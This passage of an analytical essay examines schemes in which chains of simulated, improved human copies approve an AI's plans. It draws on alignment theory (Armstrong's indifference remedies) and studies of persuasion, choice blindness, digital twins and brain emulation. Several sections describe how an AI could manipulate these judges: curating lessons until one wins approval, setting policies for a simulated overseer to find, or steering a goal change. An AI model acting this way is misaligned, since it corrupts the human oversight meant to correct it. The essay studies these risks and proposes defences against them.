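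His first remedy is a condition on how the agent learns. Let $C(u)$ mean that $u$ is the correct set of values. Then for every action $a$ and every fact $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\right] = P(C(u)\mid h)$$

This means the agent can't shift the average of the opinions it expects to end up with. Asking may move it from 50% to 0% or to 100%, but those results have to average 50%. The fact $h$ closes a loophole. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to hear that the right option is whichever is harder. Its average opinion of cakes would stay at 50%, but it would still avoid the conversation, because afterwards it could produce only one cake or death instead of three.

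An operator could borrow this idea if the AI's forecasts are honest. He asks it how likely Cn is to approve the planet, first with a randomly chosen course and then with the course the AI designed. If the forecast rises from 30% to 90%, the AI's design accounts for the difference. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a well-designed course might correct a common mistake, but he would know to examine the course. Armstrong says that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets his condition, and that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

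His other remedy is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. When the goal changes from $u$ to $v$, the designer replaces the agent's score with

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v) + \mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

The middle term subtracts the score the agent expects under the new goal, and the last term adds the score it would have expected if the change had failed. Suppose it expects 10 points under the old goal and 4 under the new one. Its expected score after the change is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. If Cn instead gave it an easy goal worth 50 points, its expected score would still be 50 − 50 + 10 = 10, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or by steering her towards the easy goal. The last term only makes sense if the change can fail, so Armstrong sends the signal through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

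An indifferent AI has no reason to corrupt the chain or to protect it. It might dismantle the computers that run the copies if it needed the parts. It would also sacrifice anything it would later value for a tiny gain now, which Armstrong accepts as a consequence of the design.

The remedy is also meant for an AI that takes its goal from the verdict. An AI that already wants the merging planet and needs only permission still gains from a pass. A designer could adjust the AI's score so that it valued a pass and a fail equally, but then it would have no reason to design a planet that deserved to pass.

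### Influencing a hypothetical judge

In Christiano's 2012 scheme, the AI can't send the modelled person a message. A reader objected that it might still influence her, because it can work out that she will look at its behaviour in her simulations. It could adopt a policy for her to find, such as treating people decently only if she makes her number easy to raise. She might conclude that meeting this condition was the best she could do for the people on Earth.

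Another reader answered that she should refuse to look at what the AI does. The process would take no input from the AI, and she would not run the AI inside her simulations until she knew how to do so safely. This would protect her from such threats, but she would lose much of her control because she would have to settle the terms without seeing what the AI did with them. *An argument against indirect normativity* withholds the details of another objection but reports that Christiano agreed it was serious.

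The same thing could happen in an ordinary chain. If Cn foresees that the AI will build something much worse after a refusal, she may approve the merging planet as the lesser evil. She might be right to approve it, but that wouldn't show that the planet was good. The operator can ask her only whether the planet is good, without telling her what he will do with the answer, but a clever copy may guess.

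Christiano has acknowledged a related weakness in the later delegation scheme. People in a possible future might notice that the AI had made a mistake early on and keep quiet, because reporting it could lead the AI to choose a different future in which they never exist. The AI would then get a favourable report without having threatened or deceived anyone.

### Comparing many futures

Selection works because it leaves out the chains that the AI didn't choose, and the averaging defence of Christiano and colleagues includes them. In their example, a marketer's advertisement makes its viewer love paperclips. Suppose the teacher could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements, with no prior reason to prefer one. Five years later, 999 of the possible teachers rate a world full of paperclips at −10, and the one who saw the marketer's advertisement rates it at +100. The average is −9.89, so the AI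 doesn't make the paperclips, even if the actual teacher begs for them.

As with the delegates' preferences, the ratings need a common scale, unless each teacher simply gets one vote. The AI also must not choose the 1,000 advertisements. If one in 1,000 advertisements makes people love paperclips, an AI choosing from a million could fill the whole list with them.

The defence also fails if most of the paths share the same influence. If the marketer made 900 of the 1,000 advertisements, most of the teachers will love paperclips, and the 100 he didn't reach will look like outliers. Likewise, if the AI that designed the merging planet wrote every available course about it, averaging over the courses won't remove its influence.

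Christiano and colleagues give an example in which nobody intends any harm. Suppose that people go mad in any atmosphere slightly different from the one they evolved in, but too gradually for an observer to tell. An AI that averages over many possible atmospheres will find that most of them lead to mad conclusions, and will dismiss the sane conclusions as exceptional. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting the average decide unless there is a good argument against it, such as that one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. They don't want to favour whatever would have happened by default, because an adversary may have shaped it.

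This exception is hard to apply to improved copies, since no human is adapted to thinking a thousand times faster or merging with strangers.

The defence can also reject a discovery. Suppose one of 1,000 equally promising books contains a sound argument that great mergers kill, and only the copy who reads it changes her mind. Her conclusion is as unusual as the paperclip lover's. The operator could give the book to the other copies and see whether they agree, but the paperclip advertisement would pass this test too, since it would presumably convert anyone who watched it.

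Sometimes the AI can't construct the comparison. It can easily consider what would have happened if it had acted differently. But to protect the teacher from somebody else's advertisement, it has to consider what else the marketer could have made, and a marketer cleverer than the AI may have options the AI can't imagine. Christiano and colleagues hope abstract reasoning about such an adversary will be enough, though they call this plausible but far from certain. They also think the question of what other agents could have done may remain open even if the AI answers every simple question honestly.

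### Persuasion and manipulation

An operator has to distinguish persuasion from manipulation in order to treat the reader of the book differently from the viewer of the advertisement. Christiano and colleagues describe manipulation partly by its result, as when someone talks a person into a position that she wouldn't really endorse. That description is hard to apply in the middle of a chain, because the chain is supposed to find out what the teacher would really endorse.

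Alternatively, we could apply something like Christman's condition and call an influence manipulative if it works in a way the person would reject if she understood it. By this standard, an AI can manipulate someone using only true statements. If it tried 10,000 orders of accurate lessons and kept one that ended in approval, C5 would probably object on learning how it had chosen the order.

Human teachers also choose lessons for their effect, but a good teacher would change the course if she learned that its conclusion was wrong. This AI would have found a course that led to approval either way. The operator can therefore ask whether the same method would have won approval for a bad planet. If so, by the same reasoning as in the Bayes example, the approval is no evidence that this planet is good, even if the copy has no objection to the method.

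The two standards can conflict. A copy might be embarrassed to learn that a comic film first made her take merged minds seriously, and reject that route even though the film led her to years of careful study. Another copy might approve of a method that would have convinced her of anything, particularly if the method, like the injection, also changed which methods she approves of. The operator needs the second standard to decide whether a verdict is evidence. The first matters because the copies may be people whom he has no right to treat as instruments.

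### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well current AI systems and several groups of human persuaders can change people's minds in conversation. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), the University of Oxford and two other universities.

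In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each group's effect with that of a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
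|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

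The AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly it supplies information. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters.

Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about equally strongly, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. These findings are a bad sign by the second standard, because they suggest the same method would work about as well for a false conclusion. They don't show that the AI's conclusions were false or that its motives were bad, since the researchers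 had told it to persuade by giving information.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the increase of about 7 pence from professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders on attitudes, or of either the AI or the humans on donations.

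These results are most relevant to the start of a chain, where the copies are still much like ordinary people. An AI that can move strangers by 13 points in a quarter of an hour could probably influence C0's opinion of C1. But the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and none of them had years to study a question or could check every claim. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), but this is weak evidence about a copy far more knowledgeable than any of them. Improved copies might be much harder to persuade, or an AI that had improved as much as they had might keep its advantage.

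An operator could already use two of the findings. He could limit the AI to short, slow messages, as the researchers did, although a copy who thinks a thousand times faster would need a different limit. He could also make each copy wait several months between her last conversation with the AI and her decision to endorse a successor. Without the delay, C1 might endorse C2 while under the AI's influence, and C2 would still be the next judge even if most of that influence on C1 had worn off by the following spring.

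## How well do people judge changes in their own views?

Even if no AI tries to influence them, copies might be poor judges of their own improvement. Before a step, C4 needs some idea of how it will change her. Afterwards, C5 has to remember C4's views well enough to say whether the change was for the better. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how well ordinary people do similar tasks.

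### Altered answers

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles and the rest rated current moral issues, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The participants then turned back to the first page, read a few answers aloud and explained them. Glue on the back of the clipboard had pulled away a slip of paper, so two of the statements they read out now meant the opposite of what they had rated. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to agree that governments should be allowed to.

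Participants noticed only 47% of the reversals, counting those they said afterwards had felt wrong. Failing to notice such a switch is called choice blindness. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one of their two reversed answers, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who didn't know what that view had been. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

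Some participants may have been too polite to tell a researcher that the form was wrong. Hall and colleagues tried to make it easy to object by setting no time limit, taking no side, and letting people say that they had misread a question or ticked the wrong box. At the end they asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and counted a late "yes" as a correction. Politeness therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result.

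People who accept a reversed version of their own answer can still hold the reversed opinion a week later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) showed this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, a study of 140 people at a Swedish university. Participants rated 12 political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet, which secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. They accepted 52% of these changes. When they rated the same statements again a few minutes later, 73% of the accepted answers were on the altered side, and 41% still were after about a week. Of the answers the tablet had not altered, 11% crossed the midpoint after a few minutes and 12% after about a week.

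The difference between 41% and 12% probably exaggerates the lasting effect, because people mostly accepted changes to answers they had been less confident about, and such opinions may drift anyway. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones. By this measure, the alteration shifted opinions by about 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 points after a week.

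Half of the participants also had to explain their answers, which made the effect stronger. A few minutes after accepting an altered answer, people who had given reasons for it had moved about 26 points further towards it than people who had corrected one, compared with about 17 points further for those who had only read it out. Strandberg and colleagues replicated their findings with another 232 people. But the effect doesn't always last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that people came to like a face more after being told that they had chosen it, but according to Strandberg and colleagues this change was gone a week later.

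These results raise doubts about approval given after a step. If somebody edits C4's record, or C5 misremembers it, C5 may sincerely defend an opinion that C4 never held and report that the step changed nothing. Asking her to justify the opinion could strengthen her belief in it. The operator should store C4's answers where neither C5 nor an AI can change them, and have C5 write down what she remembers before she sees them. The teacher's opinions about mergers are especially vulnerable because they are new and tentative, while her conviction that murder is wrong is probably safer.

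Approval before a step has a similar weakness. If an AI shows C4 a false record of her agreeing to spend a year among people who admire mergers, she may give good reasons for having agreed. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that she made the decision herself.

### Forecasts of one's own change

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) compared how much people expect to change with how much they think they have changed. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a television show. Some predicted how they would answer a questionnaire in ten years, while others answered as they would have done ten years earlier. The researchers could then compare, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change over the next decade with how much 40-year-olds reported having changed over the last one. People expected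 to change less than people ten years older reported having changed, which the researchers call the end of history illusion.

The pattern held for personality (7,519 people), for preferences such as favourite food (7,130) and for values (2,717). In the study of values, people rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security. The gap was largest among the young, but also appeared among people over 50. In another study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

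Quoidbach and colleagues did not follow anyone for ten years, so the older participants might have overestimated how much they had changed, as Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. To check this, the researchers used data on 3,808 Americans whose personalities another project had measured twice, about a decade apart. The agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the new survey, the agreement with present personality was 0.51 for remembered personality but 0.65 for predicted personality. This suggests that people predicted too little change but remembered about the right amount, although the two projects used different questionnaires. The researchers made no such check for values, which matter more to a chain of copies.

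Jarrett's other objection is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose the teacher thinks she is equally likely to care 2 points more or 2 points less about security in ten years. Her best single guess is that her rating will stay the same, even though she expects it to move by 2 points. Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and found the same gap. That answers most of the objection, but the result again depends on memory.

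*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* suggests a more charitable explanation, that people may simply know how personality tends to develop. Its young adult participants thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected neither trait to change over the next ten, which roughly matches research on people of that age. This can't easily explain the whole illusion, though, because Quoidbach and colleagues compared forecasts and memories of the same decade of life.

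Better evidence comes from comparing people's forecasts with what later happens. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) did this using data on 2,390 Americans who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, predicted their rating ten years ahead, and rated it again nine years later. Only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% had been accurate and 26% had expected too much. But on average, people had predicted a change of 0.82 points and experienced one of 0.97, which Quoidbach and colleagues consider support for the illusion. Both findings can hold because large errors by a minority can pull down the average forecast. Answers to a single question also vary with passing moods, which can make people seem to have changed more than they did.

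People also underestimate how much personality changes in general. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents rated personality traits as more stable than nearly all the others. But in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people, average levels of these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more.

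So if C4 relies on her own forecast, she may expect C5 to resemble her slightly more than C5 will. The life satisfaction results suggest that this error alone would not ruin a chain. The average change there was 18% larger than expected. If every step in a chain were also 18% larger than expected, a hundred steps expected to total at most 100 units could total 118. Errors about the direction of change may do more damage. On average, participants in their thirties, forties and fifties expected their lives to improve more than they did. A copy who is too optimistic about what a step will do for her will approve too many steps. The operator can avoid relying on forecasts by letting C4 meet a trial version of C5.

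The evidence on memory is more encouraging for retrospective approval, since people's reports of how much their personalities had changed roughly matched the real amount. But a person can know that she has changed a great deal since she was twenty and still be wrong about what she used to think of government surveillance. C5 could therefore estimate accurately how much she has changed while defending a mistaken account of her original views.

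### Opinions after a weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll measures what people think before and after they study and discuss an issue. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one that brought 526 randomly selected American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters received briefing papers with arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. They didn't have to reach a consensus, and they gave their opinions in confidential questionnaires. Another 844 voters stayed at home and answered essentially the same questions.

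Republicans and Democrats had been extremely divided on 26 of the proposals, and by Sunday they had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. On the toughest immigration proposals, Republican opinion moved by as much as 40 percentage points. Discussion seems essential, because in earlier polls that tested discussion and information separately, people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all. The people a copy talks with during a step may therefore matter more than the facts she learns.

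For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the participants again about ten months later. The table shows their average opinions on the 26 divisive proposals, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
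| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On immigration, the economy and foreign policy, where opinions had moved most, less than a third of the shift remained. Compared with voters who had not taken part, the participants showed no clear lasting change in their policy views. However, their voting intentions and actual votes about a year later did differ significantly, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

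These scores don't show whether people endorsed their own change of mind. A participant who moved two points and then moved back might remember the weekend as the one time she thought clearly about immigration, or as a time when she got carried away by pleasant company. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a public consultation should use the opinions people hold while the arguments are fresh, because memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. That is a reasonable rule for a consultation, but it relies on the views participants hold at the end of the weekend without checking whether they still endorse them later.

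The same difficulty affects the suggestion that a copy should wait several months before endorsing a successor. Most of the effect of an AI's persuasion would fade during the delay, as it did in the 2026 experiments, but the effects of this carefully balanced weekend wore off too. So a change that fades didn't necessarily come from a bad influence. After the delay, the operator could return the copy's notes and the arguments on both sides, give her enough time to check them, and then ask for her decision.

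### Reflection guided by a language model

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested an AI system that helps people work out what they value through conversation. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simple simulation in which a blue figure picked apples among other figures, each with its own orchard, and judged whether the blue figure behaved respectfully. The system, which used the language model GPT-3.5, guessed which features of the figure's behaviour a participant cared about and suggested others to consider. After about 16 minutes of conversation, each participant judged 50 more scenes, and the researchers checked how well a language model could predict those judgements from the conversation.

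It scored 68%, compared with 59% for a version that collected her explanations without the guided reflection. Guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone, and the scores were 65% and 53%. The size of this second improvement is very uncertain because there were so few participants. A conventional model trained on 30 of each person's judgements scored 79%, though the conversational system used only six examples.

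Several participants began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and ended with a more complicated one. Blair and colleagues found that the system's suggestions helped shape these ideas, although some people kept their original view. The prediction scores can't show whether the system uncovered people's existing values or gave them new ones. Participants judged the 50 scenes after the conversation, so a suggestion that changed someone's idea of respect could also change their judgements to match, and correctly predicting those judgements would still raise the model's score.

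An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by recording people's judgements before the conversation as well as after it, and by choosing the suggestions at random. If people came to care about litter mainly when the system mentioned it, the system would have had a large influence on their final view. A month later, the experimenter could show each person her earlier and later definitions of respect without saying which was which, and ask which she preferred. This would be a better measure of endorsement than asking her straight after the conversation whether it had helped.

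People in such a study can't approve their final definition of respect beforehand, because they haven't thought of it yet. They can only approve the process, such as a short conversation in which they may reject any suggestion. C0 is in the same position when she agrees to a course on merging minds. Her agreement is worth more if she knows who chooses the suggestions and what would happen if she rejected them all.

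### Would improved copies do better?

Apart from the Parkinson's patient whose stimulator made him manic, the people in these studies were ordinary adults who changed only modestly. Most moved a few points on a scale after a conversation, a weekend or ten years of normal life. A copy who thinks a thousand times faster or has merged with strangers would have changed far more, and nobody knows whether she would be better or worse at judging the change.

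There is some reason to expect an improved copy to do better. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people who scored higher on questions with a tempting wrong answer, a measure of analytical skill, corrected more of the altered answers. A copy could also have a complete record of her earlier opinions and enough patience to read it. But more interest in the subject may not help much. Political involvement made no difference in that experiment, although the politically active people in the park caught reversals on current issues more often than on general principles.

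Greater intelligence could also make a copy worse at judging how her views have changed. Giving reasons for an altered answer made people move further towards it, and a very clever copy can find reasons for almost anything. She may also find C4's old arguments so crude that she reconstructs what C4 "really meant", and so compares her own views with ones C4 never held.

The operator could measure part of this by running the clipboard experiment on the copies. He would slip altered answers into C5's record of what C4 thought and count how many she caught. He knows which answers he changed, so he can score her without knowing anything about the value of mergers. If she caught all 300 altered answers, he could be fairly confident that she misses fewer than 1% of such changes. But if she accepted half of them, as people typically do, he would have little reason to rely on her memory when she says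 that the last step left her values intact.

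## Can a person be simulated accurately, and would it be right to run the copies?

An operator can slip altered answers into C5's records only if C5 exists, and nobody yet knows how to make her. If he made her and she were conscious, he would be deceiving a person about her own past by altering those records. How hard she is to make, and whether making her could wrong her, depend on what he means by simulating the teacher.

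### Emulation, imitation and prediction

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as something that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's activity at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves as the original does and for the same reasons. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could copy her style and repeat her opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine what the brain that wrote it was like. If someone asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. "Imitation" is a clearer name for what the diary model does, since people often call emulations simulations too.

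We can also predict what a person would conclude without running anything like a copy of her. The teacher's sister could predict that the teacher would reject a planet full of screaming, and she wouldn't have to reproduce the teacher's thoughts to do it.

Some versions of the test need an emulation or imitation of a person, while others need only predictions. An operator who uses the chain as an inspection needs emulations, or imitations good enough to replace them, because C4 has to question C5 and Cn has to study the planet, perhaps for years. The 2025 uploading plan also needs an emulation, or an imitation that gradually turns into one. Yudkowsky's extrapolation needs only prediction, and so does Christiano's 2012 scheme, although its definition refers to a model of a real brain. Delegation also relies on prediction, but the AI can wait for some of the delegates to exist and then ask them.

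### How well language models imitate individuals

In the best-known attempt, from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, put each transcript into a language model's instructions, and asked the model to answer questions as that person would. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers divided the model's accuracy by how often participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers and the model gets 68% right, it scores 0.85. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the models scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 0.86 when also given survey answers. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74. On economic games, the interview-based models scored 0.66.

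Researchers now call such models digital twins. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave them a harder test. They invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions for an earlier project, and 1,784 of them took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, fairness and sharing news. The researchers gave each person's twin all the old answers and asked it the same new questions. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on the scale. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the accuracy was 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

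| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were 75% accurate, while random answers were 63% accurate. Of that 11.9-point improvement, 10.5 points could be achieved by a model that knew nothing about the person. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts did not significantly improve accuracy.

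They did improve the correlation, and Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control. Correlation is therefore the better sign that a model's predictions reflect something about the individual. But a correlation of 0.2 is weak, since it means one set of answers accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

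The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of the model given no information about the people than to those of the people they were imitating. An operator who ran a hundred chains from a hundred different people might mostly be consulting the same language model a hundred times, and a majority vote among the chains would then be weak evidence that an outcome is good.

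Some of the errors were systematic. The twins trusted other people more than their originals did, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily, and tended to treat technology as a safe tool under human control. An imitation of the teacher with these biases might judge a planet built by AI systems too favorably. Twins were also less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and their correlations were weaker on political questions.

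Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better. Other methods might do better, at least on narrow tasks. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that predicts how new respondents will react to the prices of new products, and claims success only on that task. The ethics of merging minds is much further than product prices from anything in a person's survey answers.

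### Predicting a change of mind

The test depends on what the teacher would think after study and reflection, which may differ from anything she thinks now. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, studied a very small version of such a change in opinion. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. They then had six language models predict each person's second answer.

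When given the person's real first answer, five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction, but their individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the first answer too, all six failed. The simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments were convincing bore almost no relation to those of the people they were imitating. So a model may arrive at the right new opinion without finding the same arguments persuasive. This matters in a chain because the next copy starts from those arguments as well as from the opinion.

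In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used six models, including two from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, to simulate group discussion among Korean citizens. The simulated citizens argued politely, answered each other's points, and changed sides 35% to 50% of the time. But when each one could see only its own contributions, nearly the same proportion ended up on each side as in the full discussion in five of the six models. In the deliberative polls of Fishkin and colleagues, by contrast, discussion with other people seemed essential.

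Two of their other findings are problems for an operator who wants to build a chain from language models. On six of seven questions, groups that started unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly split all finished close together. The Korean public's actual opinion lay outside the range of those final positions on five of the seven. The simulated citizens seem to converge on opinions that come from the model rather than from the people they imitate. And when the researchers added a single line reminding each citizen of its starting position, far fewer changed sides. Whether C4 ever changes her mind about mergers could therefore depend on whether the operator's instructions restate her earlier view.

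Jang and colleagues also built imitations from the records of 498 people who answered the first survey of a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The imitations failed to reproduce either the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

These appear to be the closest tests so far of what the chain requires, and neither covers more than a brief exchange or a public consultation. Nobody can check a prediction of what the teacher would think after a thousand years, because no one knows the right answer. But researchers could interview people before a deliberative weekend, predict each person's opinions at the end of it, and test whether those predictions are more accurate than simply guessing that nobody changes or that everybody moves by the average amount. If a model's predictions for a weekend are no better than those guesses, an operator has no reason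 to trust its predictions for a decade.

### The state of brain emulation

An emulation might avoid these problems, but human emulation is a long way off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, cell by cell. Complete wiring diagrams exist for a roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but a human brain has about 86 billion.

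In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fruit fly brain of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington released a model in which a worm's wiring diagram, trained to make a fly walk, controls the fly's body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, researchers explain that this kind of training can make a virtual fly walk with almost any network behind it. Eon's head of engineering conceded that the company's fly was not a full copy. Similarly, if the teacher's friends recognized her jokes and her way of arguing in a copy of her, this wouldn't show that the copy reached its conclusions as she does.

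An accurate wiring diagram of a brain might not be enough to simulate a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that most emulations so far keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they can't learn. Such a copy might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't form a new memory or take a course on merging minds. If its makers added learning but got the rules slightly wrong, the author expects something like the effect of long-term medication. The copy would be recognizably the same person, but its learning, emotions and personality would gradually diverge from hers. The author also estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, so running a hundred chains at once would need at least a million.

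### Errors that come before the first step

A slightly inaccurate copy may be good enough for a single question. Its answer about what the teacher thinks of the planet will probably be close, and anyone can check by asking her. But in a chain, the inaccurate C0 also decides whether C1 is a fit judge, and C1 learns by the same faulty rules. By C5, there is no real person to compare the copy with. Pohl and colleagues call a similar problem simulation drift. Their models needed a person's real opinion to start from, but after one simulated round, the next starting point is simulated too. Such drift adds to the errors that build up even when the simulation is perfect.

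*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about Christiano's 2012 scheme, argues that every simplification in a model of a brain amounts to a value judgement. Hunger makes its author less charitable and worse at analysis, so a designer might leave hunger out. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others who suffer. A copy without hunger might think more clearly but, after several hundred simulated years, no longer see why pain matters.

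Small inaccuracies do less harm if the teacher's values are far from any boundary between attractors. The operator could also measure some of the drift by letting an emulation and the real teacher each live an ordinary year, with no improvements, and then comparing their opinions. Running several emulations would show how much opinions vary by chance alone. If the real teacher's opinions fell well outside the emulations' range, the operator would know that some of the changes in the chain of copies came from errors in the emulation and not from anything the copies had learned.

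### Would the copies be people?

The more accurate a copy is, the harder it is to treat it as just a tool. Some philosophers, most famously John Searle, deny that running the right program is enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Others think that anything with the causal organization of a human brain would be conscious. An operator who isn't sure which view is right has to consider that running the copies may create people.

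In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called one version of this danger "mind crime". An AI that wanted to understand human psychology might create vast numbers of conscious simulations, watch how they reacted, and destroy them once it had learned what it needed. It could do this without being cruel, and people outside might not notice, because everything would happen inside the AI's own reasoning. An AI that searched through 10,000 chains for one that approved its planet could do the same in each chain.

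Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her values by tricking her into thinking she has escaped, then erases her memory and adjusts her mind if she chooses badly. It keeps returning her to earlier states in which she is more productive, and finds that she does her best office work when she believes she is just back from a holiday. It also plans to make short-lived copies of her that each solve part of a problem and then end. Bradley and Saad argue that it would be grossly wrong to treat a human this way, and that Emma's mind is no less developed than a human's. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until these problems are resolved, though they don't claim that it could never be done ethically.

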